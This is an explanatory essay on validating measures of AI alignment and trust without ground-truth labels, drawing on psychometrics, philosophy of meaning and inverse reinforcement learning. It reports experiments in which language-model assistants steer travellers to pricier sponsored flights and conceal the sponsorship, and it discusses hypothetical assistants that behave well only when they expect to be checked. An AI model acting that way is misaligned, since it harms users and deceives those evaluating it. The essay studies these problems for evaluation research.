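# Validating measures of AI trust and alignment without ground-truth labels of intent and behaviour

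## What the measures claim and which labels are missing

An AI system is aligned, in the common use of the word, when it does what the people responsible for it want it to do. It is trustworthy when people can depend on it for some purpose without coming to harm. Developers, buyers and regulators want to score systems on both properties. A formal measure is an explicit rule that turns observations of a system, or of its users, into a score. Validating a measure means checking that its scores mean what people take them to mean. The usual method is to compare the scores with ground-truth labels, which record the correct answer for each case and which people trust independently of the measure. For a program that scores X-rays for signs of a tumour, pathologists can provide these labels by examining the tissue.

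Alignment measures mostly lack ground-truth labels. These labels would have to cover the system's behaviour in uses that have not happened yet and the intent of the people responsible, meaning everything they want from the system, including what they never wrote down. For some purposes, they would also have to cover the system's motive, meaning whatever in the system explains why it acts as it does and predicts how it would act in other circumstances.

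The difficulty is older than AI. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to validate a test of an attribute that nobody can measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies their argument to benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI models. In the 1980s, engineers took up the related question of how far people should trust machines, after finding that operators followed computer advice even when it was plainly wrong (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, 2023).

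### A flight and a formula

Suppose that a traveller asks an AI assistant to book "the best" flight to Mumbai. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, ran an experiment close to this one. They gave language models the job of assistant on a flight-booking site whose owner suggested, without insisting, that the assistant favour a few sponsoring airlines. Each model then chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of 23 models recommended it more than half of the time. The models date from 2025 and earlier, so the rates may not hold for current systems, but the set-up makes it easy to write down the quantity that an alignment measure is supposed to estimate:

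$$G = \sum_{s} P(s)\, d\big(b(s),\, b^{*}(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a situation: the request, the person making it, the flights on sale and anything else that affects the choice. $P(s)$ is the situation's share of the system's real use. $b(s)$ is what the assistant does there, and $b^{*}(s)$ is what the people responsible for it wanted it to do. The distance $d$ is 0 when the two match and rises to 1 as the act gets worse. $G$, the gap, is the average distance between intended and actual behaviour.

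In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, $b^{*}$ is "recommend the cheaper flight" and $d$ is 1 for the sponsored flight and 0 otherwise, so a model's gap is its rate of sponsored recommendations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight 74 percent of the time when the traveller seemed well-off and 27 percent when the traveller seemed poor. Its gap would be about 0.69 on a site where nine customers in ten are well-off. If the proportions were reversed, the gap would be about 0.32, with no change to the model.

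The choice of $d$ matters as much. Under the definition in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), an agent's action counts as aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can pass as a reasonable step towards the task, even if it is not the optimal one. An assistant that books a decent flight at a middling price would score 0 on that rule, but could score 1 on a rule that accepts only the cheapest. An average also hides rare disasters. An assistant that causes a trivial annoyance worth 0.01 on every booking has the same gap of 0.01 as one that books perfectly 99 times and then sends the traveller to the wrong country, scoring 1. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) reports stress tests in which systems with equal predictive performance diverged sharply in such rare cases.

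Published measures often have this form, with something observable in place of $b^{*}$. The measure in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) covers ten values. For each value, it records whether a model's statements favour it (+1), oppose it (−1) or leave it aside (0), and does the same for the model's actions. It then adds up the differences between statements and actions and divides by 20, which gives a result between 0 and 1. Because the model's own statements are the reference point, a model that professes bad values and acts on them gets a perfect score, which would be a serious flaw if the measure were meant to capture alignment rather than consistency.

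### Four labels

Calculating $G$ exactly requires knowing the intended act for every situation, what the assistant actually did, and how far that fell short, including when nobody was watching. The formula doesn't include motive, which fits current practice. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), much research takes alignment to mean that a system "behaves as intended", because scientists understand so little about what goals, if any, these systems have. Motive still matters, though, as a way of guessing at the acts nobody saw.

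The traveller's "best" flight might be the cheapest, the fastest, or one that leaves no earlier than seven, and the traveller may want all of these without having said so. Test designers create the missing label of what the user wanted by writing the preferences themselves. In *UserBench* (2025), the assistant discovers a simulated user's preferences only by asking. *AcCoRD* (2026) builds on the same tasks with a pool of options in which exactly one satisfies every preference. Wu and colleagues made price the main difference between the flights. Some benchmarks instead treat the request as fixed and complete, and an audit, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), reserves its lowest mark on this point for them.

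For a real traveller, part of the label is only hard to collect, since a long enough interview would bring out most of it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that the rest may not exist. An intention can be the literal instruction, the broader goal, the consequence the person expected or an outcome the person would have endorsed, and these may point to different flights. People also reconstruct intentions after the event. If the flight is late and the traveller misses a wedding, "I wanted a reliable airline" becomes part of the request, and on that basis nearly any bad outcome counts as misalignment. Großmann proposes fixing the target before anyone knows the outcome, which works for preferences the traveller already had. But someone who has never considered whether a tight connection is worth a saving of $30 has no preference to report, and the way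 the assistant asks may well create one.

The site's owner, who is also responsible for the assistant, wants the commission. More interviews will not reconcile conflicting wishes. The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have proposed settling such conflicts by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than searching for a single correct set of values, but replies that it is then difficult to define a fair process.

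Even when the intent is settled, someone has to judge whether the booking met it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates whether an agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy in force and whether it was right to commit itself. An assistant could find a suitable seat, break the fare rules of the traveller's employer, and pay for a non-refundable ticket when it should have asked first. A grader who records a single "success" has to combine all three judgements in one mark. Reaching a verdict needs only an expert's time if the criteria are clear, but if they are vague, there may be no single correct verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating is correct. If ten travel agents split five–five on whether a one-stop flight at two-thirds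 of the price was "the best", the split may not reflect an error by any of them.

There is, however, a fact about what the assistant would do in situations nobody has observed, at least as a set of probabilities. Testing the assistant in any one situation is easy, but there are far too many situations to test, and nobody knows $P(s)$ for next year's customers. Tests also sample a narrow part of real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of the benchmarks it surveyed, or 68 percent, rely on isolated single-turn exchanges, but few people book a trip in one message. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell tests from real use, may also act differently when tested.

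The remaining label is the reason the assistant acted. Imagine two assistants that book the cheaper flight in every test. One does so because it serves the traveller. The other has learned to do so whenever a price check seems likely, and will favour the sponsor once nobody compares prices. Their test records are identical, although their behaviour outside the tests will differ. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that calling an act strategic deception requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which depend in turn on what the model would do in other scenarios. They consider such labelling difficult at best, and think the facts about current models may leave more than one answer open. This label is the most likely of the four not to exist at all. It is also easy to assume a motive without noticing. Wu and colleagues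 describe models that seldom recommend the sponsored flight as showing "baseline moral override", but a habit of picking the lower price would produce the same low rates.

### What a bathroom scale can and cannot get wrong

A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same number when the same person steps on it twice. A reliable scale can still be wrong, for example if it reads five kilograms heavy every morning. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the unobserved property it is named after. Many scales also estimate body fat by passing a weak current through the feet. That estimate changes with how much water the person has drunk, so it partly reflects something other than fat. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later observable outcome, such as a diagnosis of diabetes. A measure can have one of these properties and lack another. The scale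 that reads five kilograms heavy, for example, still ranks people correctly and will forecast diabetes about as well as an accurate one.

*The Benchmark Trap* contrasts AI benchmarks with a scale, which can be tested with a 20-kilogram dumbbell. Benchmarks measure abstract objects that have no definite metric, so they can be checked only indirectly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists three such checks: whether the tasks cover the whole property, whether the score agrees with an outside criterion such as performance in deployment, and whether it correlates with related measures but not with unrelated ones. Researchers often omit much simpler precautions. Among the 445 benchmark articles that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed, only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites this figure in warning against relying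 on benchmark results alone.

Even repeating a measurement can be hard. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the flight experiment from its published description and at first got a sponsored-recommendation rate of 4.7 percent, where the original figures implied about 65. The AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output, had reached its text limit before giving a verdict. In a second part of the experiment, the judge could read the tested model's private reasoning and marked the sponsorship as disclosed to the user because it found the word "sponsoring" there. This produced a concealment rate of 3 percent, against roughly 96 in the original. After they fixed these faults, the fitted base rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was about 69 percent, against 70 in the original.

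In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined construct validity directly. They start from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's condition that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. HELM Safety, a suite of safety benchmarks, reports one score for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and readers might take that score for a model's tendency to refuse. Stewart and colleagues took the pass and fail records of 81 AI models on 398 requests, hid a fifth of the records, and compared statistical models by how well they predicted the hidden ones. The best statistical model with a single underlying trait had a log-loss of 0.322 (lower is better). One with separate traits for blunt requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reached 0.258, so the single HarmBench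 score blends several tendencies. The result applies to this pool of AI models, and any errors by the two AI judges that graded the answers would affect it.

An alignment score covers much more than refusals, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to measure a single trait. In the main experiment by Wu and colleagues, for example, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight only 28 percent of the time. In another of their experiments, the traveller had asked for a different airline, and when the model brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 percent of the time.

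### Trust and trustworthiness

Some measures assess a user's attitude (trust) rather than a property of the system (trustworthiness), and either can exist without the other. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines both in terms of a contract, an explicit statement of what the person expects the system to do. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if they perceive it as trustworthy in this sense and accept vulnerability to its actions, so a measure taken when the person has nothing at stake does not measure trust.

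On this account, trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it. If the traveller trusts the assistant because of its polished interface, making the assistant worse at choosing flights would not change that trust, so the trust is unwarranted even if the assistant is excellent. Researchers can therefore test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the system's real trustworthiness (for example, by handicapping the system or replacing it with an oracle), and measuring trust again. The size of the shift indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

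Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers, define appropriate trust by an equation:

$$T_{\text{human, agent}}(\text{belief}) = TW_{\text{agent}}$$

The left side of the equality is how trustworthy the person believes the system to be, and the right side is how trustworthy it is. The person over-trusts the system when the belief is above the true value and under-trusts it when the belief is below. Trust is calibrated when repeated use corrects the belief until the two sides are equal. Appropriate trust need not be warranted, since someone who trusts a system because they admire its interface may hold the right belief by luck.

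Both definitions contain the system's actual trustworthiness. If the contract is "book the flight I would want", a natural value for that trustworthiness is $1 - G$, so every label missing from $G$ is missing here too. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by setting the trustworthiness themselves, which works where they know which answers are right. In one study that Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues describe, participants worked with systems of 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent reliability and then reported their trust on a questionnaire. The manipulation test needs only a change in trustworthiness, not an absolute level, but someone must still know that the change happened and in which direction. If engineers deliberately break a flight assistant's arithmetic, they know its trustworthiness fell. If they retrain it to put the traveller first, they may not know whether its trustworthiness rose or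 whether it only learned to look better in tests.

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers on trustworthiness from two AI-ethics conferences and found that 34 gave no explicit verification or validation. About a third of the 43 were normative studies, so not all of the 34 had a measurement to validate. Among the other nine, surveys were the most common method. Surveys record attitudes, so they are better evidence of trust than of trustworthiness, and the reviewers criticise the field for conflating the two. They also identify the underlying problem, which is that there is "no ground truth" about which objective trustworthiness value corresponds to a given performance or explainability score.

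Researchers have therefore turned to other evidence, such as agreement among judges, correlations with things they can observe, tests withheld from developers, models with planted faults and records of deployment. Each uses something observable in place of the missing label. For instance, agreement between two graders about the flight can substitute for the correct verdict, provided that they do not share a mistake. Judging each kind of evidence means identifying the assumption that replaces the label and what the score can still show if that assumption is false.

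## Theory: whether intent can be recovered from behaviour

Behaviour is the most obvious substitute for a label of intent. An evaluator can treat the flights an AI assistant books as evidence of its motive, just as a travel company can treat the flights customers choose as evidence of what they want. Philosophers and computer scientists have found two obstacles to such inferences that remain even with perfect records. First, a record of past acts always fits several rules that disagree about future acts. Second, even a complete record of every act, including future ones, does not show which acts were mistakes.

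### Plus, quus and gavagai

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, reading Ludwig Wittgenstein, imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the person has always used "+" for a different function, "quus", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* writes as follows:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

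If the sceptic is right, the person should have answered 5. Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and full access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour, so the puzzle is whether any fact makes it true that the person meant plus, not how anyone could find out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes two problems with replying that the person was disposed to answer 125 all along. First, some numbers are too long for any human brain to add, so people have no disposition to give their sum, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Second, people make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit might mean plus and add incorrectly, or might mean some other function and calculate it perfectly. An observer can't tell which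 without already knowing which answers are errors.

Quus is at least the more complicated hypothesis. The philosopher David Lewis thought this settled the matter, since going on to add is doing the same thing as before, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Paul Boghossian replied that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright objected to appeals to simplicity on another ground, which is that people know what they mean without working out the simplest account of their past usage. This last objection has little force against an evaluator of AI systems, who is an outsider and has to infer everything anyway. Simplicity is then a sensible bet about unseen behaviour, but it can lose. The flight assistant that serves travellers until nobody compares prices is a quus-like system. Its rule has an extra condition, and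 training could produce that condition if it rewarded good results on checked bookings only. (A theorem about alignment tests, which belongs with held-out audits, makes the point precise.)

W. V. O. Quine had raised a related doubt about translation. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one. Pointing and asking "gavagai?" won't distinguish the two translations. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* adds a case from his student Donald Davidson, in which a speaker calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean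 blue and be wrong about them. An interpreter can keep either reading of the word by adjusting the belief attributed to the speaker.

Davidson thought it harmless that several readings of a person's intent can fit the same behaviour, and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison holds only while the readings lead to the same action. Whichever scale is used, the same room is warmer, but the choice between two readings of what a traveller wants may well change which flight gets booked.

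Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, asked what could narrow the possible interpretations of a person. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis proposed six constraints. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter takes Karl to believe and desire what he ought to by the interpreter's own standards, with allowances for Karl's evidence and upbringing. Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each act has the highest expected utility given those beliefs and desires. Another constraint favours simple and uniform assignments of meaning. Lewis accepted that there may be no interpretation that satisfies every constraint perfectly, and that different compromises may then give different answers, as with the confused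 desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two different interpretations of someone's desires could both satisfy all the constraints perfectly. A proof that they could would only convince him that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are less hopeful in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. Three charitable interpreters with different values and evidence will interpret the same person in three different ways. They argue that replacing charity with decision theory leaves the interpreter with a method that underdetermines the answer, does not apply to ordinary people, or requires information the interpreter cannot have. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) defends Lewis's theory and attributes several common objections to misunderstandings of it.

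Charity, which means interpreting an agent as desiring what it ought to desire, is a fair starting point for understanding customers, who mostly want what other people want. Using it on an AI assistant means assuming the alignment that evaluators are trying to test. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, suggested a different constraint, which is to interpret an individual through its kind. An internal state in a defective Texas Instruments 58C calculator may play an abnormal role there, yet it still counts as storing a certain number because it does so in other 58Cs. Lewis admitted that it may be unclear which kind an individual belongs to. A language model's kind could be its exact copies, its earlier versions or language models in general, and these could support different accounts of its motive.

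### Rewards that explain any behaviour

Computer scientists put the same question in a form that allows proofs. They describe an environment by its states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A policy $\pi$ picks an action in every state, so it plays the part of $b(s)$ in the formula for the gap. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives a number to each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The quality of a policy is its expected total reward,

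$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an observed policy and looks for the reward function behind it.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. For a reward that depends only on the state, written as a vector $R$, and a policy that always takes action $a_1$, the condition is

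$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\succeq\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

$P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ lists the long-run reward from each state if the person follows the policy. The inequality requires that deviating for one step never increases the long-run reward. If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the inequality holds for any policy. A traveller who cares about nothing could have booked any flight, so no booking can rule out that explanation. Ng and Russell used tie-breakers to exclude such answers. They preferred rewards under which the observed action is better than the alternatives by a wide margin and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes, added a penalty that pushes the reward to zero in most states. The researcher chooses these tie-breakers, and different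 ones would select different rewards.

Rewards that aren't trivial have rivals too. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that one can give every state an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policy is best. Suppose that a traveller can fly from home to Mumbai directly for $600, or through Doha for $200 and then $300. The reward is minus the price in hundreds of dollars, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Let the potentials be 4 for home, 10 for Doha and 0 for Mumbai.

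| Step | Original reward | Change from shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to Mumbai | −6 | 0 − 4 = −4 | −10 |
| Home to Doha | −2 | 10 − 4 = +6 | +4 |
| Doha to Mumbai | −3 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −13 |

The route through Doha originally totals −5 and the direct flight −6. After shaping, the totals are −9 and −10. Both have fallen by 4, the potential of the starting point, so Doha is still the better route. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* derive the general rule that shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action available in state $s$, and so cannot change their order. The original reward describes somebody saving money, while the shaped one appears to describe somebody who loves arriving in Doha and hates leaving it. This difference doesn't affect the choice of flight, but it would mislead anyone who read the individual numbers as a record of what the traveller enjoys.

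### The traveller who wants to overpay

So far we have assumed that the traveller chooses perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They also assume that the observer has complete knowledge of the policy and the environment, so further observation would add no information.

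Even so, every reward function remains possible, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores it and produces $\pi$ regardless. The most troublesome rival reverses the person's wishes. Define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose a traveller always books the cheapest flight. The pair $(p, R)$ describes someone who wants to save money and is good at it. The pair $(-p, -R)$ describes someone who wants to spend as much as possible but always chooses the worst option for doing so. Both make identical bookings, but a helpful assistant would give the first traveller the cheapest seat and the second the most expensive.

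A wrong guess can do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm by regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned. They apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that any policy the helper adopts will have at least half of the worst possible regret under some possible reward function. Suppose each of two flights may be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the traveller. If one is worth 1 and the other −1, booking the wrong one gives a regret of 2. A helper that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected reward of 0, so its expected regret is still 1.

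Most people would dismiss the incompetent spendthrift as a needlessly complicated story. The paper's main contribution is to test that intuition with a formal version of Occam's razor, in which the complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A short instruction to apply $p$ to $R$ turns any compatible pair into the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three absurd pairs from the policy using a few short instructions, so all three are close to the minimum complexity of a compatible pair. The first combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. The second combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The third reverses the signs of both halves of the second. Reversing the signs of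 the sensible pair $(p,R)$ also takes only a short instruction, so $(-p,-R)$ is about as complex as $(p,R)$.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account of a person must specify where their judgement fails and by how much. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The policy records what people would pay, but not which part of the price was a mistake. People also disagree across cultures about what counts as a mistake, and even one person's view can change between occasions, so any particular verdict is extra information that the program must include.

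Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the strength of their result depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, because one could design a language in which the true pair is a single character long. They restrict their claims to languages that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign. Even then, small differences in complexity can matter. The usual simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit, so if reversing the signs took ten bits, the prior would still favour the sensible pair over its mirror image by about a thousand to one. But the choice of language determines which of the two is longer, and no amount of data will change the ratio, since both predict the same acts. The absurd pairs are a more serious problem, because if a sensible account of someone's biases takes thousands of bits more than the bare policy, a simplicity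 prior will all but rule it out. Changing the measure of complexity does not obviously help. The absurd pairs remain simple even when running time is counted, and limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each absurd pair has one trivial half.

The pair that rewards whatever the person does is an extreme form of what economists call revealed preference, an idea people often use in milder versions. It implies that the traveller who misses the wedding wanted to miss it. An alignment measure that took $b^{*}$ from customers' purchases would come close to this extreme, and could give a perfect score to an assistant that talks people into sponsored flights. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar case, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from the sales that they like the products. The sales are consistent both with rational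 buyers who wanted the products and with buyers whose wishes the advertisements overrode.

### What more evidence and more assumptions can settle

More varied evidence helps to identify what people want if they choose well. A traveller who took one cheap flight may have cared about the price, the airline or the departure time, and watching the same traveller as prices and timetables change will separate these. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that observing optimal choices across all possible environments removes this kind of ambiguity, except for harmless changes of scale. Variety does not help with the incompetent spendthrift, who wants to spend more but books the cheapest flight at every set of prices, just as a thrifty traveller would.

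Observers need something besides observation to rule out the spendthrift. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong. Since the impossibility result applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share such assumptions.

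Some of the necessary assumptions are very weak. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite is enough to rule out the spendthrift. It does not rule out a reward function that rewards whatever the person does, because under that function people always get what they want. To exclude it, the observer must also assume that people make mistakes, and must have some idea where they make them. A popular model in inverse reinforcement learning assumes noisy rationality, in which the probability of an act grows exponentially with its value. This allows for random slips, but real biases are systematic, so an observer using the model will mistake a repeated error for a preference.

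Another possibility is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house that only a pair of tens in Bob's hand can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his manner that his hand is stronger. Her call fits both explanations, although the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a computer program, inspecting her code could reveal whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But that requires knowing that a variable named "cards" tracks the cards, and an AI model's internal numbers have no names. One could also tell Alice what Bob holds and see whether she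 changes her mind, much as some experiments on motive change what a model believes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, with humans, conclusions from such tests already rely on many normative assumptions.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) take a more practical approach. A reward is identifiable if it is the only one that fits all the data anyone could collect. They accept that several rewards may fit equally well "even in the infinite-data limit", and they call such a reward partially identifiable. For several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between two courses of action, they work out exactly which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged. They also work out which changes would not affect the result when the reward is used for a given purpose.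 The ambiguity does no harm if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result for that purpose. For example, shaping the reward changes neither the expert demonstrations nor which policy is best, so this ambiguity does not matter when the reward is used to find the best policy.

Applied to the gap $G$, the same test gives different results for intent and motive. The incompetent spendthrift wanted a different flight from the thrifty customer, so ambiguity about intent changes $b^{*}$ and therefore the score, even with every purchase on record. But all planner-reward pairs that fit the assistant's complete policy predict the same acts, so evaluators who had that policy could disagree about the assistant's motive without affecting $G$. In practice they never have the complete policy, so their difficulty with motive resembles Kripke's, because a limited record allows many possible continuations.

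### Distances between rewards

A developer who has settled on some statement of what people want may still ask how close a learned reward comes to it. Comparing the two numbers for each step is no use, because the two columns of the Doha table would look far apart although they recommend the same route. Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that allows for this, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward to a standard form, which *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes as

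$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn at random from distributions that the evaluator chooses. The distance is then

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \rho\big(C(R_1),\, C(R_2)\big)},$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two standardised rewards. To see that the standard form removes shaping, put the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ in place of $R$ and write $m$ for the average potential. Everything cancels:

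$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\big(\gamma m - \Phi(s')\big) - \big(\gamma m - \Phi(s)\big) - \gamma\big(\gamma m - m\big) = 0.$$

The correlation takes care of differences in scale.

When a reward depends only on the state that a step leads to, the standard form just subtracts a constant, and the distance follows directly from the correlation of the raw rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut. Let a booking session end in a cheap seat, a sponsored seat or no booking. The intended reward is 2, 1 and 0 for these outcomes, and the learned reward is 1, 2 and 0. If the three outcomes have equal weight, both rewards average 1, and their deviations from the average are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). The correlation is therefore

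$$\rho = \frac{(1)(0) + (0)(1) + (-1)(-1)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5, \qquad D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.5}{2}} = 0.5.$$

A learned reward of 27, 17 and 7 would be at distance 0 from the intended one, because it is the same reward multiplied by ten with 7 added. The distance also depends on the distribution the evaluator chooses, just as the gap depends on the choice of $P(s)$. If "no booking" has a weight of 80 percent and the two seats 10 percent each, the distance between the two rewards compared earlier falls to 0.35. With 10 percent for "no booking" and 45 percent for each seat, it rises to 0.73.

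Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one bounds the regret, under the true reward, of a policy that is optimal for the learned one. In their experiments, this distance also predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in unseen environments. Few alignment measures have such evidence of predictive validity.

*STARC* (2023) strengthens the guarantee. Its distances are also built on a standard form, which each reward is then scaled to unit length in before the comparison. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains the resulting scale from 0 to 1. Near 0, two rewards rank policies in almost the same order, and near 1 in almost the opposite order. Almost all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5, so a score of 0.45 is little better than picking a reward at random.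 The guarantee concerns policies that the second reward, $R_2$, ranks at least as high as some alternative. Let $w$ be the most that somebody could lose under $R_1$ by following such a ranking, as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst policies under $R_1$. Then, for a given environment, there are positive constants $L$ and $U$ such that

$$L \cdot d(R_1,R_2) \;\le\; w \;\le\; U \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

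A small STARC distance means that relying on $R_2$ can cause only a small loss, and a large distance means that the loss will be large in the worst case. Any other distance with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors. These guarantees apply to one environment at a time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order under given transition probabilities and a given discount. A reward that matches the intended one on the test site may therefore differ from it on a site where the same clicks have different consequences.

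Neither distance recovers the missing label, because both take two stated rewards as input. In the experiments by Gleave and colleagues, one was a "ground-truth reward" that the experimenters knew. For the traveller, somebody would have to write that reward down. If they left out the wedding, a system with a distance of zero would pass as aligned despite being indifferent to the wedding.

Even without a reference, the distances can measure how far apart the rewards that fit the same behaviour are. If they were all close together, it would hardly matter which was the true one. The distance between the two columns of the Doha table is 0, so nobody needs to choose between them. The thrifty traveller and the incompetent spendthrift have rewards $R$ and $-R$, with a correlation of −1 and the largest possible distance, 1. The evaluator cannot tell these two apart from the behavioural record alone,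 and has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

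## Agreement statistics: grading the judges without an answer key

When several judges grade the same cases, an assumption about how their mistakes arise can also replace an answer key. Suppose three AI judges mark ten thousand flight bookings as good or bad, and nobody has time to check their work. Accurate judges usually agree, so if these three often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong. If they also make their mistakes independently, we can calculate how often each one is wrong from their agreement rates.

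In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate doctors' error rates without knowing the right answer for any patient. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) credits them with the first treatment of this problem. Their method starts with a provisional answer for each patient, such as the majority opinion. It counts how often each doctor departs from the provisional answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the doctors who depart less, and repeats these steps until the numbers settle. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because the true answer is a class that nobody observes.

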